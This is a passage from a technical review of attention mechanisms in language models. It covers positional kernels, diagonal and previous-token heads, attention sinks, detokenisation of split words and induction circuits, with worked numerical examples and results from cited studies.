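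The WavePrune method ignores each pair once the distance between tokens exceeds one full turn of that pair. In the two-frequency example, the first pair stops contributing after 6.3 tokens and the second after 12.6. The score at distance 13 falls from 7.5 to 0, and in the 14-token text, the last token's weight on itself rises from 46% to 89%.

In Qwen3-8B, WavePrune removed the ghost lines and kept the line at lag 1. It also raised the model's score on HELMET, a set of long-text tests, from 35.7 to 40.0 without further training. Scores improved in four of the five models tested. The method changes every head, so removing the ghost lines may not be the only cause of these gains, but they suggest that the models do not need most of the repeats.

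This may explain some of the faint long-range lines in early layers. The two heads in layer 1 of Llama 3 with lines at both lag 1 and lag 3,827 are an example. Those lines are 3,826 tokens apart, and over that distance each of the three fastest pairs returns to within a tenth of a turn of its starting angle. The distant line could therefore be a partial copy of the previous-token line. Both heads' distant lines were also at least four times as strong on random tokens, as one would expect if the rotations produce them.

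### Positional kernels in GPT-2

GPT-2 uses learned position vectors, so a first-layer key is approximately the sum of a part from the token and a part from its position. The model rescales each vector before attention, which makes the split inexact, but the scale is nearly constant.

The score splits in the same way, and the softmax turns the sum into a product. If Pₙᵢ is the exponential of the positional part of the score and Cₙᵢ is the exponential of the content part, the attention weight is:

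Aₙᵢ = PₙᵢCₙᵢ / Σⱼ PₙⱼCₙⱼ

Dividing the positional factors by their sum gives the head's positional kernel, which is the set of attention weights the head would assign if every position held the same token. Suppose the kernel gives three positions weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the token at the second position has a content factor of 4 while the others have 1. The products are 0.1, 1.2 and 0.6, so the final weights are 0.05, 0.63 and 0.32. The second position gets the most attention because of its content, even though the kernel favors the third, which is the nearest.

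The 12 heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small have three types of kernel:

- Heads 3, 4 and 7 have local kernels, which fall off sharply within a few tokens.
- Heads 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10 have kernels that decline slowly over a long stretch of text.
- Heads 5 and 11 have nearly even kernels.

The kernels depend only weakly on the current token, and the local ones keep the same shape as they move along the text, so they produce a regular band. The model has to learn this regularity, because nothing in its design links the vector for position 50 to the one for position 51. RoPE builds a dependence on relative distance into the attention scores.

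Kernels also help distinguish heads that match the same kind of content. Heads 1, 5 and 10 all attend to earlier copies of the current token. The kernels of heads 1 and 10 give more weight to recent copies, while head 5 weights near and distant copies almost equally. A head can therefore compare tokens by content and still give more weight to nearby ones.

One measure of a kernel's width is its effective number of tokens, 1 / Σᵢ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the kernel's weight on position i. A kernel spread evenly over 50 tokens has an effective number of 50. In later layers the split into content and position is only approximate, because earlier layers have changed the position information. Averaging a head's keys at each position over about 500 texts still gives a stable estimate.

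By this measure, local kernels in GPT-2 small are most common in the third and fourth layers, while the second has more broad ones. This is consistent with the attention distances that Vig and Belinkov measured.

### Finding the previous token without exact positions

GPT-2's sharpest previous-token head, in layer 4, does not need to look up the position vector one step back. If each group of ten neighbouring positions shares a single averaged vector, the head still attends to the previous token almost exactly as before, and the model's output barely changes. Performance starts to degrade seriously only with groups of about 50 to 100 positions.

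The missing information comes from the causal mask. With this mask, early heads that spread their attention over all previous tokens write a trace of each token's position into the residual stream. The trace matters, because preventing every fifth token in layers 0 to 3 from attending to its immediate predecessor disrupts the layer-4 head's pattern, even though the original position vectors are intact.

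Several heads in layers 1 to 3 use this trace to locate the previous token approximately. They give higher scores to later positions, and the mask removes everything after the current token. The current token would then score highest, but these heads also give low scores to tokens that resemble it, which leaves the previous token with the highest score.

Suppose the fifth token's attention scores for positions 1 to 5 rise in steps of 2, from 2 to 10, and 6 points are then subtracted from its score for itself because the two tokens match. The scores become 2, 4, 6, 8 and 4, so the fourth token gets 85% of the attention. If the fourth token is the same word as the fifth, its score also drops by 6, and the third token gets 76% of the attention instead. GPT-2's early previous-token heads also have trouble with repeated words.

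The head in layer 4 combines the signals from these less precise heads. Its second-strongest diagonal has only 1% of the weight of its strongest, compared with 33% for a typical early previous-token head in layer 2. Blurring the position information just before layer 4 hardly affects the layer 4 head, while doing the same just before layer 2 badly damages the layer 2 head.

A head with RoPE can attend to the previous token in the first layer, because the rotations provide exact relative positions from the start. In GPT-2, the sharpest previous-token attention takes several layers to build. This may be one reason local attention peaks in layers 2 to 4 of GPT-2 small, while previous-token heads in Gemma, Llama and Qwen are unusually common in the first two layers.

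## Whether a diagonal means similarity, and what self-attention adds

A main diagonal can come from content as well as position. Every vector points in the same direction as itself, so a head that gives high scores to similar tokens may give the highest score to the current token. Early layers of image models seem to match similar tokens, but the evidence for language models is weaker. Attending to the current token also looks redundant, because the residual stream already carries that token's vector to the next layer. Two studies removed the current token's contribution to the attention output during training, and average performance did not fall in either.

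### When a token matches itself best

Leaving out RoPE's rotations and the division by √dₖ, the score of token i against token j depends on the two tokens' vectors and the query-key matrix M:

sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ

If M is the identity matrix, the score is an ordinary dot product. If all vectors also have the same length, the score depends only on the angle between them, so each token scores highest against itself, and only a token with an identical vector can tie.

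This argument fails if the vectors differ in length. The vector (1, 0) has a dot product of 1 with itself but 3 with (3, 3), which points 45 degrees away. Most transformers rescale token vectors before each attention step, so large differences in length are uncommon at that point.

For other matrices, it helps to split M into a symmetric part S and a skew-symmetric part N:

S = (M + Mᵀ) / 2

N = (M − Mᵀ) / 2

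Swapping the two tokens leaves the score from S unchanged and reverses the sign of the score from N. When both tokens are the same, swapping them changes nothing, so the score from N equals its own negative and must be zero. Therefore, only S, the symmetric part of M, can affect the scores on the main diagonal.

The skew-symmetric part can still change the attention weights on the diagonal, because it changes the other scores in each row. For example, if M is the identity, the vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) each score 1 against themselves and 0.6 against each other, so b's attention weight on itself is 60%. Adding a skew-symmetric matrix to M can raise the score of b against a by 0.8, to 1.4, and lower the score of a against b by the same amount. Both vectors still score 1 against themselves, but b's attention weight on itself falls to 40%.

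A symmetric M does not guarantee a diagonal attention pattern either. The negative identity matrix is symmetric, but it gives each token its lowest score against itself.

A real head also compares only some features of its tokens. In GPT-2 small, token vectors have 768 numbers but queries and keys have only 64, so M discards most directions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* finds that high scores arise when features of the query and key align within small subspaces. Whether two tokens count as similar can therefore depend on the head.

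RoPE's rotations cancel when a token attends to itself, because the distance is zero. M therefore determines the main-diagonal scores in these models too, apart from the contribution of bias vectors such as those in Qwen2.5.

### The query-key matrix in trained models

Trockman and Kolter (2023), in *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, examined the query-key matrices of a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet. In many heads, the diagonal entries of M itself were clearly positive, so M looked like a noisy identity matrix. This pattern faded with depth. In language models it was less clear, and the diagonal entries were often negative.

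The trace of M is the sum of its diagonal entries. If the components of the token vectors are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average score of a token against itself equals the trace, and the average score between two different tokens is 0. A positive trace therefore favours the main diagonal of the attention matrix, and a negative trace disfavours it.

Trockman and Kolter also show how a matrix like this can produce a band. Their model adds a position vector pᵢ to each token's content vector xᵢ. With M equal to the identity, the score is:

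(xᵢ + pᵢ) · (xⱼ + pⱼ) = xᵢ · xⱼ + xᵢ · pⱼ + pᵢ · xⱼ + pᵢ · pⱼ

If the content vectors are random and unrelated, the first term is large on the main diagonal and averages zero elsewhere, and the two middle terms average zero everywhere. That leaves the last term, which is largest for positions with similar position vectors, usually nearby ones. In this case, content produces the main diagonal and position produces the band around it.

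With sine and cosine position vectors, the last term is a sum of cosines of the distance between the tokens, the same form as the RoPE score with all phases at zero. A head that matches similar vectors can therefore produce a band that reflects position alone. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that image patches in the same row or column also have similar position vectors, so in images the pattern need not be limited to nearby patches.

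Trockman and Kolter started training from this structure, with M close to a scaled identity plus noise and the product of the value and output weights close to a negative identity. This raised a small vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86.7% to 91.4%. Accuracy was only 88.7% with random position vectors, and 87.4% with sine and cosine position vectors but ordinary starting weights, so the gain depended on combining the weights with suitable position vectors. On ImageNet, the gain was up to 4.1 points in a shorter training run but only about half a point in a longer one.

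In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) studied 16 image models from six families. They used singular value decomposition to split each M into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key, with a strength for each pair. The head matches tokens that share a feature if the two directions are the same, and links tokens with different features if they are at right angles.

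The average cosine between paired directions, weighted by strength, was high in early layers and generally fell with depth. Some models, including several trained without labels, became more similarity-based again in their last few layers. For a single head, this average equals the trace of M divided by the sum of the strengths, so it measures the same tendency that Trockman and Kolter observed.

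Pan and colleagues also tested attention directly on 2,001 images, each showing a group of similar objects and one that differed. In the early layers of most models, patches attended mainly to the same kind of object. Deeper layers attended more to the background and to different objects. The early layers of these models therefore match similar content, but the matching patches can be far apart, so similarity alone doesn't make a head local.

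*The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) measured how symmetric M is in language models. M was more symmetric in models that read text in both directions, such as BERT, than in models that predict the next token, such as GPT and Llama 3. The difference also appeared in vision and audio models.

They explain this by how training changes M. When token j helps predict token i, training adds a multiple of xᵢxⱼᵀ to M. In a model that reads in both directions, token i also helps predict token j, which adds a similar multiple of xⱼxᵢᵀ, and the sum is roughly symmetric. In a next-token model, only earlier tokens help predict later ones, so training tends to produce a few columns in M with unusually large values.

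This result does not explain early diagonals. BERT has only a faint main diagonal despite its relatively symmetric matrices, while Gemma, a next-token model, has strong diagonals in many heads. In the 12-layer two-way models that Saponati and colleagues trained, the late layers were more symmetric than the early ones. A symmetric M can also have a positive or negative trace, so symmetry does not show whether tokens match themselves.

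### Testing with repeated tokens

Repeated words help distinguish similarity from position, because a first-layer head that matches content alone attends equally to every copy of a word. If "the" occurs five times in the visible text, the current copy gets at most 20% of the attention. A positional head can put almost all its attention on the current copy, however many others there are.

A similarity head should therefore have a strong diagonal at rare words and a weak one at common words. Checking this is more informative than replacing the text with random tokens, because a random token still matches itself. The check works best in the first layer, before context has made copies of the same word different.

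The three first-layer heads in GPT-2 small that match repeated tokens are a good test case. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* defines a duplicate-token head as one that puts almost all its attention on tokens identical to the current one. In a text without repeats, each token matches only itself, so these heads should produce a main diagonal. The matching becomes visible when tokens repeat, because head 5 spreads its attention over all copies of a token, except for some common tokens such as commas and "and".

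In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied what duplicate-token heads do in GPT-2 small. In one of their test sentences, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the missing last word should be "Mary". At the second "John", two of these heads attend mainly to the first "John" and pass on information about its position. Later heads use this information to avoid predicting "John" again. The useful attention in this task is far from the main diagonal.

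The same heads also attended strongly to earlier copies in sequences of random tokens, so this behavior does not depend on grammar or meaning. Wang and colleagues' evidence for matching comes from the attention patterns; they did not test whether M itself gives identical tokens the highest scores.

The test can miss heads that combine similarity with position, such as head 1, whose attention to copies falls off exponentially with distance. If it fell off steeply enough, the head would attend only to the current token and look purely positional, even in a text full of repeats. Placing two copies next to each other could still reveal that the head responds to similarity.

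Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) give a more general test in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. They swap earlier parts of the text and check where the attention goes. A head is positional if its weights stay at the same positions, and symbolic (their term for content-based) if its weights move with the content. They prove that a head can be fully both only when its scores for all earlier tokens are equal.

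Urrutia and colleagues applied the test to Gemma-2-2b, using a prompt with 256 statements about people's favourite colours followed by a question about one of them. Heads tended to be positional in early layers and symbolic in late ones. This is some of the best evidence against the idea that early language-model layers attend locally because neighbouring tokens are similar. However, the balance shifted with where the answer appeared in the prompt, and they measured attention from only the final token.

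The swaps also leave the current token in place, so the test can explain a band or a sub-diagonal but not the main diagonal. Repeated tokens remain the better test for the main diagonal.

Many heads may fall between the two types. Urrutia and colleagues describe a task of finding the last earlier occurrence of a symbol, which requires both matching the symbol and giving more weight to recent tokens. They prove that a purely positional or purely symbolic head of a simple kind cannot solve the task, while a single RoPE head with two frequencies can. One frequency is zero, so it matches content regardless of distance, and the other gives more weight to recent positions.

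A head can also match similar tokens without producing a diagonal. *The self hating attention head* describes a GPT-2 head that links tokens of the same category, such as "cat" with "dog" and "horse", or "Monday" with "Tuesday", but does not attend to the current token or its repeats. If no other token belongs to the category, the head attends to the start of the sequence. Its M must raise the score for tokens of the same category and lower it for identical tokens, which fits the negative diagonals that Trockman and Kolter often saw in language models.

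### Similar outputs near the diagonal

*Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* takes the dot product of the output vectors of every pair of tokens in a 128-token text, for each of BERT's heads. High values appeared across the whole text in layer 1 and near the diagonal in layer 6. In layer 11, the last layer, they were mostly between tokens in the same sentence.

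This is the opposite of what one might expect if neighbouring tokens started out similar and gradually became more distinct. Local attention can make neighbouring tokens similar, rather than result from their similarity. Suppose a head averages the value vectors of the last five tokens, and all value vectors have the same length and are at right angles to one another. The outputs at two adjacent positions share four of their five vectors, so their cosine similarity is 0.8. It falls to 0.6 for outputs two positions apart and to zero for outputs five apart. The similarity matrix of the outputs therefore has a band along its diagonal, although no two of the value vectors were similar.

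A previous-token head, by contrast, need not make adjacent outputs similar, because each output depends on just one token, and a different one each time. The scattered pattern in layer 1 therefore does not rule out local attention there. The dot products also depend on the lengths of the vectors, so a few long vectors could account for many of the high values.

The study also found a diagonal in the attention weights. Summed over many texts, the heads' attention matrices were concentrated on the main diagonal or one step to either side. The matrix for a single text often looked different, with strong columns and scattered entries. The study attributes the diagonal in the totals to weak entries there that occur in every text and add up, while the stronger entries fall in different places each time. An averaged matrix can therefore make self-attention look more important than it is in any one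 text.

### What a token gains by attending to itself

A head that attends only to the current token adds a transformed copy of a vector already in the residual stream. The feed-forward step can transform that vector without attention.

The added copy can still change the vector. In the vision transformers that Trockman and Kolter examined, the product of the value and output weights tended to have a negative diagonal. Such a head subtracts part of a token's vector when the token attends to itself. If the head attends to a band instead, it subtracts a local average, which could emphasise how a patch differs from its surroundings. In language models the diagonal was often positive.

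In *SparseBERT*, Shi, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested how much the main diagonal matters by letting BERT-base learn the importance of every entry in the attention matrix during training. Each of the 12 heads in a layer had its own table of importances for texts of 128 tokens, and all layers shared these tables. Entries next to the main diagonal became the most important, followed by those for special tokens, while entries on the main diagonal became the least important.

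They then trained BERT-base with the main diagonal removed. The table compares this model with their ordinary model and a model with entries removed at random. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks, SWAG tests common-sense reasoning, and SQuAD tests question answering.

| Test | Full attention | Main diagonal removed | Random entries removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average, development set | 83.8 | 83.9 | 83.4 |
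| GLUE average, test set | 79.7 | 80.3 | 79.4 |
| SWAG accuracy | 82.5 | 83.5 | 81.6 |
| SQuAD 1.1, F1 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 87.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 74.2 |

Removing the diagonal did no measurable harm overall, though the score on one GLUE task's development set fell from 69.0 to 67.9. Shi and colleagues attribute the result to the residual stream, which carries the token's own information past the attention step. They also prove that transformers without a main diagonal can still approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function.

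The experiment is limited as evidence about early layers. All layers shared the same importance tables, so it could not show whether the diagonal matters more in some layers than in others. BERT also already puts little weight on the current token. The model trained without the diagonal from the start, so it could adapt, and removing the diagonal from a trained model could do more damage.

A causal model cannot simply drop the main diagonal, because its first token has nothing else to attend to. Zhai (2026), in *Exclusive Self Attention*, changes the head's output instead. If yᵢ is the weighted average of the value vectors and vᵢ is the token's own value vector, the new output is:

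zᵢ = yᵢ − (yᵢ · vᵢ) vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖²

This removes the part of the output that points along the token's own value vector. Zhai trained models of three sizes on about 100 billion tokens each and compared their average accuracy on eight tasks.

| Model size | Standard attention | Exclusive self attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion parameters | 53.22% | 53.48% |
| 1.3 billion | 56.16% | 57.19% |
| 2.7 billion | 58.06% | 59.42% |

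The average improved at every size, but in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reading-comprehension test BoolQ fell from 65.5% to 62.3%. In separate experiments with that model, the reduction in prediction error grew as Zhai lengthened the training texts from 512 to 16,384 tokens.

Zhai's exclusive self attention removes more than the main diagonal, as *Looped Diffusion Transformer* (2026) points out for an image model that uses it. Suppose a token's own value is (1, 0), its neighbour's value is (0.6, 0.8), and each gets half the attention. The ordinary output is (0.8, 0.4). Deleting the token's own contribution leaves (0.3, 0.4), while exclusive self attention leaves (0, 0.4), because it also removes the part of the neighbour's value that points in the same direction as the token's own. The better scores therefore do not show that the main diagonal alone was harmful.

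Zhai's motivation was that attention outputs in a 1.3-billion-parameter model pointed in much the same direction as the token's own value vector, especially in deeper layers. In GPT-2, this alignment is instead high in the early layers, falls towards the middle and rises slightly at the end. Possible causes include attention to the current token and similarity among the value vectors of all tokens.

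The second cause can have a large effect on its own. If any two value vectors have a cosine of 0.25, an even average over thousands of them has a cosine of about 0.5 with each one. The output then looks aligned with the token's own value even though the token's weight on itself is close to zero. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) therefore also compares the output with other tokens' values. It trains models that remove an arbitrary direction as well, to check whether any benefit depends on removing the direction of the token's own value.

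Exclusive self attention may also help by letting a head put unwanted weight on the current token without adding anything to the output, since the method removes that token's own value. Zhai notes that the main diagonal can then act as an attention sink. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the method still improved prediction error when both models had separate learned sinks.

### The diagonal as an off-switch

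Even in an ordinary transformer, a token's attention to itself can be useful because it stops a head from mixing that token with others. Mixing averages the tokens' vectors, which makes them more alike. For example, if two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and both attend evenly to the pair, both outputs are (0.5, 0.5). Over many layers, repeated averaging can make tokens hard to tell apart, a problem known as oversmoothing.

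Súkeník and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B by replacing the attention matrices with uniform ones, and the token vectors became considerably more similar. The residual stream and the value and output weights can in principle counteract the effect, but in trained models they rarely did so fully.

A head can avoid mixing information between tokens in two ways. It can attend to a sink whose value vector is close to zero, which adds almost nothing, or it can attend to the current token, which adds a transformed copy of that token and nothing from the others. Súkeník and colleagues call the first a hard off-switch and the second a soft one. They prove that, under certain conditions on the token vectors, only a sink can reduce the output to zero.

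They also suggest why sinks are more common than diagonals. Training usually penalises large weights, and for the query-key matrix the penalty amounts to the sum of its singular values, the strengths that Pan and colleagues measured. Suppose a text has a start token and T others, whose vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The head needs a score of κ for the token it selects and 0 for the rest.

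For a sink, every token has to recognise only the start token. The matrix that does this has one nonzero column and a single nonzero singular value, so its cost is:

cost of a sink = κ√(T + 1)

For a diagonal, each token has to recognise itself. The matrix is κ times the identity, with T + 1 singular values of κ each:

cost of a diagonal = κ(T + 1)

With 100 tokens including the start token, the sink requires 10κ and the diagonal 100κ. With 10,000 tokens, they require 100κ and 10,000κ, respectively. The sink's single large column is an extreme case of the structure that Saponati and colleagues found in next-token models.

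Real token vectors are not all at right angles, which can make a diagonal even harder to produce. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.99, the identity matrix gives each a score of 1 against itself and 0.99 against the other. The gap is only 0.01, so the head needs weights 100 times as large to separate them as clearly as two unrelated tokens. In a second theoretical result by Súkeník and colleagues, a diagonal also becomes harder to produce when tokens share most of their content and differ only in detail. In images and sound, where neighbours are often similar, a head that matches content may therefore produce a blurred band more easily than a sharp diagonal.

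The simple comparison counts only the resources used by the query-key matrix. A diagonal head also gives each token an update. If that update is useful, a model with a sink has to use extra resources to produce it in the feed-forward step, so the diagonal can use fewer overall. If the update is not useful, it interferes with the token's vector, and the sink is better even where the diagonal uses fewer resources.

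The comparison also assumes that a head identifies the current token by its content. With RoPE, a head can instead use the same query and key for every token, so that the rotations alone make it attend to distance zero. M then needs only one direction before rotation, however many different tokens the text contains. This could help explain why diagonal heads are fairly common in Gemma, although Súkeník and colleagues leave a full comparison for RoPE to future work.

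Diagonal attention may also help create sinks. The first token of a causal model can attend only to itself, so its attention output never contains information from other tokens. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested whether this helps turn it into a sink. They forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer, then counted the heads in which that position received an average weight above 0.3.

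| Model | Share of heads before | Share of heads after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | 15.1% |

The 16th token became a sink in four of the five models, with a weaker effect in Mistral. Forcing self-attention only in the early layers produced most of the effect. An ordinary diagonal head doesn't turn every token into a sink, because other heads in the same layer still mix information. But if all the early heads isolate one token, later heads in most of these models attend to it much as they attend to the first token.

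## What heads that attend to neighbours compute

In language models, many near-diagonal heads gather the pieces of a split word or name at its last token. Others copy the previous token's identity, which lets a later head continue a repeated sequence. Some heads with wider bands average the recent text into a rough summary of its vocabulary. None of these computations requires neighbouring tokens to be similar.

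### Joining the pieces of a word

A tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", none of which has the meaning of the whole word. Under a causal mask, only the last piece can attend to all the others, so the model has to assemble the word there, a process researchers call detokenisation.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, describe detokenisation as the first of four overlapping stages in a language model. They found that early layers put a larger share of their attention on the previous five tokens than later layers do, and that removing the first layer ruined the model's predictions. The first result could also be due to attention sinks, which lower the share for nearby tokens in later layers. The second could be due to the loss of the layer's feed-forward step, which was removed along with its attention.

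Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested whether Llama-2-7B assembles a word's pieces into a single vector at the last piece. They inserted that vector into a prompt to repeat a word and checked whether the model wrote out the whole word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, it did so for up to 64% of multi-token words. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked, so the model may not assemble every word this way.

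They also measured attention in 5,571 two-token words. In the first two or three layers, the second token attended strongly to the first, but this attention fell by up to about 90% in later layers. Single-token words also attended to the token before them in the early layers, but less strongly than the second token of a word attended to the first.

Attention only brings the pieces of a split word together, and the feed-forward steps turn them into a word. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the feed-forward updates that matched the whole word. These updates occurred in about 5% of layers. Removing them reduced the share of words they could recover from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random updates had little effect.

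### Separating attention from the feed-forward step

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two steps more precisely. They split words that are normally a single token and, near the end of the model, compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the unsplit word. In Llama-2-7B, the vector for "po" + "or" had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with that for "poor", but "err" + "or" reached only 0.48 with "error".

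The words "error" ("err" + "or") and "poor" ("po" + "or") share their second piece, so any difference at that position must come from the first piece through attention. Busigin and Pinter ran the model on "error" but replaced one attention output at "or" with the output from "poor". The final vector moved towards "poor". Across 6,409 such pairs, replacing the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from 0) closed 53% of the gap on average. No other single component had as large an effect.

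The next experiment used pairs of words that share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". Replacing the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while replacing the same layer's feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore passes on information about the first piece, and the feed-forward step combines it with the second.

Attention affects the final vector much less when the tokens don't form a single word. Replacing the attention output closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. The same layer moves information in both cases.

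Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward step as retrieving words from an inner lexicon. But when Busigin and Pinter scaled the output of the layer-1 feed-forward step from zero to its normal size, the similarity to the unsplit word rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. A simple lookup that either finds the word or fails would produce a jump.

Both steps occurred in all 12 models tested, but their depth depended on how the model represents position. The table shows the first layer, counting from 0, at which the vector at the last piece carried enough information to close 80% of the gap. ALiBi lowers attention scores in proportion to distance.

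| Position information | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 6 | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | 1 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute positions | 5 | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

The models with learned positions include two versions of GPT-2, where precise previous-token attention takes several layers to develop. Busigin and Pinter suggest that this kind of delay explains the difference, but they did not test the idea. In longer words, information about the first piece moves through the middle pieces towards the last one over successive layers.

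Artificial splits are useful because the unsplit word provides a correct answer to compare with. However, this method excludes rare words and names that have no single-token form, and detokenisation probably matters most for these.

### A name in the first layers

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023), a series of posts from Google DeepMind, studied how a model recognises names. The researchers gave Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer language model, the names of 1,500 athletes and asked which sport each one plays. A single name token is usually not enough to determine the sport, since a token like "Duncan" can be a first name or a surname.

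For example, the name of the baseball player George Brett might be two tokens, "George" and "Brett". Before layer 0, the vector at "Brett" contains no information about "George". In layers 0 and 1, attention heads at "Brett" attend to "George" and add a transformed copy of its vector. The copy occupies different directions in the residual stream from the surname's own vector, so later layers can use the order of the names.

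After layer 1, the vector at "Brett" contains both names, but a linear classifier still identifies the sport poorly. The feed-forward steps in layers 2 to 6 then convert the pair of names into information about the person. By layer 6, the classifier identifies the sport with about 90% accuracy. In layer 16, a head at the end of the prompt attends to "Brett" and retrieves the answer.

To check this account, the Google DeepMind team replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages and gave the model only the name. The classifier still reached 85% accuracy at layer 6 and up to 94% with more layers. Accuracy collapsed when they instead disabled attention in layer 0 or layer 1. For this task, the model therefore needs the early attention layers mainly to combine the names.

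The team also replaced the attention weights, which vary from one two-token name to another, with fixed averages. This reduced accuracy only slightly further than their earlier simplifications had. The heads can therefore work without adjusting their attention to the particular names, which would be hard to explain if they depended on comparing "George" with "Brett".

The test used only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above one half, so the result applies to names that the model can mostly match to the right sport. The task is also narrow because it covers only three sports. Predicting other facts may require more context than the name.

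### Copying the previous token

Previous-token heads also help a model continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues found a circuit that does this in a two-layer model without feed-forward layers. One head in the first layer attended mainly to the previous token and, to a lesser extent, to the current token and the one two steps back. Several heads in the second layer, called induction heads, used its output to predict B after the pattern A B … A.

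Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give an example from the opening of *Harry Potter*, where the name "Dursley" occurs repeatedly. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursleys" into "D", "urs" and "leys", and the text has already contained the word once. The second time, the circuit predicts "leys" after "urs" in three steps:

1. At the first "leys", the previous-token head copies information about "urs" into the residual stream.
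2. At the second "urs", the induction head forms a query that matches this information, so it attends to the first "leys".
3. The induction head copies "leys" and raises its probability as the next token.

The first step is necessary because the second "urs" and the first "leys" initially have nothing in common, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. The previous-token head creates the match by recording the preceding token at each position. Elhage and colleagues showed that the circuit also works on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the head has to do this for any pair of tokens.

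Olsson and colleagues tested whether the previous token's identity is really the missing ingredient. They changed the keys so that each one already included part of the key before it:

new kⱼ = a kⱼ + (1 − a) kⱼ₋₁

Training sets a value of a between 0 and 1 for each head. Changing the keys in this way lets a single attention layer do what normally takes two. One-layer models with the changed keys made better predictions as a text got longer, which ordinary one-layer models hardly do. Deeper models with the changed keys also developed this ability earlier in training than ordinary ones.

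The evidence that induction heads matter is strongest in small models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing these heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on sequences of artificial tokens. A 3-billion-parameter model became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing as many other heads had little effect.

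Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, describe induction heads that attend to the ends of multi-token words and copy the meaning of the whole word. Removing the heads that copy individual tokens made the models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. Detokenisation puts the assembled word at its last token, so the heads that copy meaning may depend on that earlier step.

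An induction circuit can use a duplicate-token head instead of a previous-token head. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes how the duplicate-token head finds the earlier copy of the current token and passes on its position. The induction head then attends to the position after that copy. This requires position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has from the start but a model with RoPE does not.

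Induction may help explain why lines at lag 1 are more common in early layers, because the previous-token head has to come before the induction head that uses it. It does not explain the previous-token heads near the end of models such as Qwen2.5, where few layers remain to use their output.

### A summary of the last 50 tokens

Six of the 12 heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small (heads 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10) have similar positional kernels, with weights that decay exponentially over about 50 tokens. If the weight falls by a factor of e every 50 tokens, the current token gets only about 2% of the head's attention, so counts based on a 10% threshold miss these heads.

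Together, the six heads approximately produce a bag of words, a summary of the words in a text that ignores their order. The softmax divides each token's positional and content factors by a sum over all tokens. Each weight therefore depends on every other token, which makes the output harder to describe simply.

For these heads, however, the sum stays fairly constant from one text to another because it averages over so many tokens. An exponential kernel of this width has an effective number of about 100 tokens. If the content factors were independent, the sum would vary only about a tenth as much as a single token's factor. Treating it as constant gives a simple formula for the combined output of the six heads:

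output ≈ Σᵢ pᵢ g(xᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the shared kernel's weight on position i, and g(xᵢ) is a fixed vector for the token at that position. Each token's contribution therefore doesn't depend on the other tokens. Swapping "dog" and "man" in "dog bites man" changes each word's weight by only about 4%, so the output barely changes.

The first feed-forward step can use this summary to identify the kind of text. One of its neurons distinguishes British from American text, and another responds to religious writing. The simplified formula can predict these neurons' activity from the model's weights and a single sample text. The predictions generally track how a neuron's activity rises and falls and show whether it is on or off, but they are wrong by about 0.5 at individual tokens.

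The formula has several weaknesses:

- It uses the kernels for one current token, "the", and assumes that other tokens would give similar results.
- The start token takes up much of the attention in roughly the first 50 positions, which weakens the summary there.
- The sum is less constant for heads 6 and 8. Head 6 favours informative words and head 8 favours common ones like "of", so their sums depend on the mixture of words in the text.

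The residual stream also has only 768 numbers, too few to hold a separate count for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, so the summary must be compressed. Models with RoPE could build similar heads from its low frequencies, but the GPT-2 analysis does not show that they do.

### Removing the distant text

If early layers process mainly local information, removing distant text should hardly change their output. Google DeepMind researchers tested this in another part of the *Fact Finding* series. They ran passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, through a model and recorded the residual stream at a given token. They then reran the model on only the last one, five or ten tokens, ending with that token, and compared the two residual streams at every layer.

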